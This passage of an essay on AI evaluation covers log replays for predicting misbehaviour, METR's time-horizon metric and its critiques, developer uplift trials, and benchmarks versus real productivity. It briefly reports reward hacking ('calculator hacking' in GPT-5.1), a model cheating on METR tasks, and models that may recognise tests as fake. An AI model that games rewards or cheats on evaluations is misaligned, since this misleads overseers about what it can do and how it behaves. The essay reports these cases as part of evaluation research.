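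Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, partly because little had changed. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", a trick for earning undeserved reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

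Those differences are a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots. A recorded chat can continue from any point, but an agent halfway through a job needs the same files, websites and search results the original agent had, and these may have changed. The main experiments left out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a separate experiment on agents that use many tools, Williams and colleagues had to simulate the tools. They call the results promising, but a model might also recognise a simulated tool as fake.

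*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes LURE, a method that replays a recording of a real agent run and adds a test request at the end, so the model has a history of genuine work when it reaches the test. Researchers can therefore test situations that users have not produced, though the added request can still look suspicious.

Outsiders have no access to private logs, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats. The predictions were weaker but still informative.

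Plain replays still can't detect rare events. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 cases in 100,000, and a model could do something disastrous far less often than that. Many of the risks that the UK institute tests for, such as sabotage of research, arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models, so there are no logs of them to replay. A model that knows how companies use it would also have good reason to suspect that such a task was a test.

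## Whether benchmark scores track results in real work

OpenAI could check its replays against what users saw after each release. Benchmarks of ability need a similar check, in which researchers measure several models both on the benchmark and in actual jobs. This would show whether models with higher scores also do better at work, whether a score of 60% goes with success on about 60% of real tasks, and whether results at work improve about as fast as scores do.

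Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a benchmark and finish 10%, 20% and 40% of the jobs that a firm gives them. The benchmark ranks the models correctly but greatly overstates the share of jobs they finish. It also overstates the improvement from the worst model to the best in percentage points (40 rather than 30), but understates it as a ratio, because scores doubled while the share of finished jobs quadrupled.

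A correlation between benchmark scores and results in real work mostly shows whether the two rank models in the same order. A high correlation is easy to get, because almost any two measures that have risen for several years will correlate strongly across the models released in those years, even if the measures have little to do with each other. Comparing models released at about the same time is a harder test, but it needs more than a few models, since two unrelated rankings of three models agree completely one time in six.

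### A score in human hours

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to express benchmark results in a unit that also applies to jobs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The agent may need far less time, or more.

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Their tasks ranged from single steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems rated at eight hours. Professionals in software, machine learning and security made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length *t* of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate. They then ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted the curve

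*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *h* is its 50% horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The models' 80% horizons turned out to be four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Taking five as typical gives a *β* of about 0.86. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then complete 80% of tasks that take people 24 minutes and 20% of those that take ten hours.

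The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Rating tasks for messiness

Kwa and colleagues listed five ways in which their tasks differ from real work, which Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes at length:

- A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be.
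- No task involves other agents to work with or compete against.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it.

Researchers identified 16 "messiness" factors that distinguish real work from benchmark tasks, such as whether a task is novel or its environment changes, and used them to score every benchmark task that takes a person at least a minute. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. When the researchers split the tasks into a messier and a tidier half, success rates improved over time at a similar pace in both, with no sign of levelling off in the messier half.

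Witkin thinks METR should have made results on the messier half of its tasks the headline, because those tasks are closer to real software work and no model passed more than 30% of them. That is a fair complaint about the length of the time horizon, but it doesn't affect how fast the horizon grows. If messiness makes a task as hard as a tidy one four times as long, the horizon on messy tasks is a quarter of the published one and doubles just as often. Progress on messy work would then lag by two doublings, or about 14 months at the 2019–2025 pace.

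The analysis can't show that the same holds for an ordinary job, though, because even the messiest tasks in the suite are scored automatically and involve no colleagues. The trend could be different for work that involves colleagues and has no automatic scoring.

In another experiment in the paper, one closer to a real job, METR gave agents and outside contractors issues from its own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the METR engineers who maintained that code, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A horizon therefore reflects how long tasks take a competent newcomer. If an agent has a five-hour horizon, people who already know the code might do the same tasks in 17 minutes to an hour.

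### Running out of long tasks

Time horizons have become harder to measure as models have improved. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses.

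The suite had 228 tasks by then, but most no longer helped. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from April, notes that Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 shortest tasks, so those tasks give almost no information about the task length at which its success rate falls to half. It also criticizes METR's chart for cutting off the top of the confidence interval. A METR employee replied that the intervals are wide mainly because of uncertainty about the tasks, which affects all models alike, so most differences between models are still significant. The employee agreed that Opus 4.6's true horizon was beyond what the suite could measure.

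Longer tasks are hard to write even with enough money. METR and Epoch AI built a set of tasks called MirrorCode, but it was less like the existing tasks than METR wanted, and models seem to have partly mastered it while it was still in development. Another reply to the post points out that most work that takes people 16 hours or more is not fully self-contained. Adapting such work so that an agent can do it alone may produce a long task that doesn't resemble any real job.

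Cheating has made the numbers even less certain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of about 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, 71 hours if METR excludes them, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest revision, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. In one new task, models designed evaluations for METR to use, but its staff found none of them useful.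 Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit METR's earlier list of differences, since automatic scoring had kept most such judgements out of the original suite.

### Disputes over the human times

Witkin's more serious objection concerns the people who set the times. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' contacts, and for the largest group of tasks it averaged only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, though it added bonuses for speed. Witkin argues that specialists might do the long tasks much faster but the short ones hardly any faster, in which case the true horizon has grown more slowly than METR reported.

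*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 or 28 hours. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

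The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people had done the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time could change. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark's annotators underestimated how long the easiest fixes take, which would make the early models look worse and the growth look faster. Witkin is therefore right that uneven errors can distort the trend, although nobody has shown that they distort METR's trend by much.

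Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. If so, part of what looks like steady exponential progress may come from the choice of scale.

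### Tasks that researchers hand to agents

AI companies can compare such curves with results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described how coding agents perform on research tasks inside the company. The first two rows below show the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human help, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those figures, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

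| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon in real work doubled about every five months, no slower than METR's long-run trend, but at 80% it hardly changed. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% estimate is especially rough because it lies far below the shortest band. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar figure. He extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of early September, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so those internal horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes. When he matches the models more closely, the ratios fall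 to 33 and 41.

Naam concludes that the charts greatly exaggerate both what agents can do and how fast they are improving. His evidence on what agents can do is strong, since even a 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings. However, he converted the long horizons in this comparison from ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR measurements. He lists this among the objections to his argument. Another objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. If one task in five can't be done as asked, no agent will reach 80% at any length, whereas people had completed most of the tasks in METR's original suite. The 50% figures are less sensitive to this problem, and they show agents improving quickly at real work.

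Task length is also a poorer guide to difficulty in real work than in benchmarks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and 25% of those that involved writing the code to run a finished model. A firm that knows only an agent's average time horizon can't tell how well the agent will do on either kind of task.

Unaided completion is also a strict standard. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, but an agent that needs one correction in an afternoon may still be very useful. The mix of tasks also changes. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half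 of 2026. If OpenAI's researchers also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, success rates will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

Most comparable figures from Anthropic are secret. The company gave METR internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Newsroom America reports METR's conclusion that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but outsiders can't compare that estimate with the models' benchmark scores.

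### From a slowdown to an unclear speed-up

Completing a delegated task is also different from making a person faster. METR tested whether AI made developers faster in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), but Willison noted that the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

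The slowdown result is dated because it concerns tools from early 2025. The finding that developers misjudged their own speedup is more useful, because it casts doubt on every survey in which workers estimate their own gains. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much sounder takeaway than the claim that AI slows developers down.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 newcomers finished 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no effect. METR (2026) regards these figures as unreliable because the design depends on developers being willing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and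 other developers refused to join the trial. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Some also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

These problems probably hide some of the benefit. METR believes that developers were getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say how much more. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged some developers from taking part, regardless of what they thought of AI.

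METR's next design gave up some realism to avoid the selection problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone did the same task, making a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active work. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

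This kind of comparison could show whether benchmarks rank models in the right order for people who work with them. So far it covers only two models and one task, and the task is tidy in that it can be scored by completion time alone. The pilot also has no group working without AI, so the 1.8 figure is the gain from using a better model and can't be compared with the results of the earlier trials.

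### More code and fewer extra products

Even if everyone writes code faster, a company may not ship much more software. Three kinds of result are easy to confuse:

| Outcome | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated completion | Agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone | Time that people spend on requests, checks and repairs |
| Individual speed | Developers finish their tasks 4% or 18% faster | Waiting for reviewers and other teams |
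| Finished products | A company releases 30% more software | Whether anyone wants the software |

An agent can complete many of a developer's tasks without saving the developer time. Suppose it finishes 46% of a developer's three-hour tasks, and the developer does the rest from scratch. If writing the request and checking the result takes 50 minutes per task, the average task takes 2.45 hours and the developer saves 18%. If that work takes 90 minutes, the average is 3.1 hours, which is longer than without the agent.

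Whether faster individual work leads to more products depends on the rest of the organization and on how it measures output. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and the number of pull requests per developer then doubles. The developers may not have done twice as much work, because a target for pull requests gives them a reason to split their work into smaller ones.

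A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, looked at finished software as well as code. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Such a gap can arise because coding is only part of the work behind a release. If coding takes up 36% of that work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else stays the same, output rises by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 56%.

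Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that code review is one of the slow steps between coding and output. They compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using 300 million records of code changes, tasks and meetings. Coding productivity rose, but output rose by less. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more code to read, reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. We might expect this if maintainers would send back much of the code that passes tests, as METR found with SWE-bench.

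None of these measures is quite the same as productivity, which Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, defines as the value a team produces divided by the money it spends. For example, a team can deliver quickly without building anything valuable.

### Isolated tasks and whole jobs

In their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham predicted that progress on office benchmarks would coincide with gains in real usefulness, mainly for isolated tasks that people hand to an assistant. They expected workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, but did not think high scores would mean that agents could take over whole jobs.

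The trends have fit the first part of this prediction well. Unaided completion of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI doubled between March and October, in a year when the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about tenfold. But the levels were far apart, and the evidence comes mostly from software and AI research, so it supports the prediction less well for the lawyers, bankers and designers whose work these benchmarks sample. Brand and Burnham also don't say how strong a correlation they expect, and even a strong one over 2026 would prove little because nearly every measure rose.

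Evidence from companies also fits the second part. In an earlier report in its research series, OpenAI wrote that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and it expected overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments. Chen and Stratton's review bottleneck is close to what Brand and Burnham meant when they wrote that checking would become critical.

If agents learn to review code about as well as maintainers do, review will become less of a bottleneck and more of the extra code will reach users. The same rise in a coding score would then be worth more to a company than it was in 2026. The relation between scores and finished products therefore depends on how firms organize their work as well as on the benchmark, and a firm would have to measure it again after changing who reviews the work.
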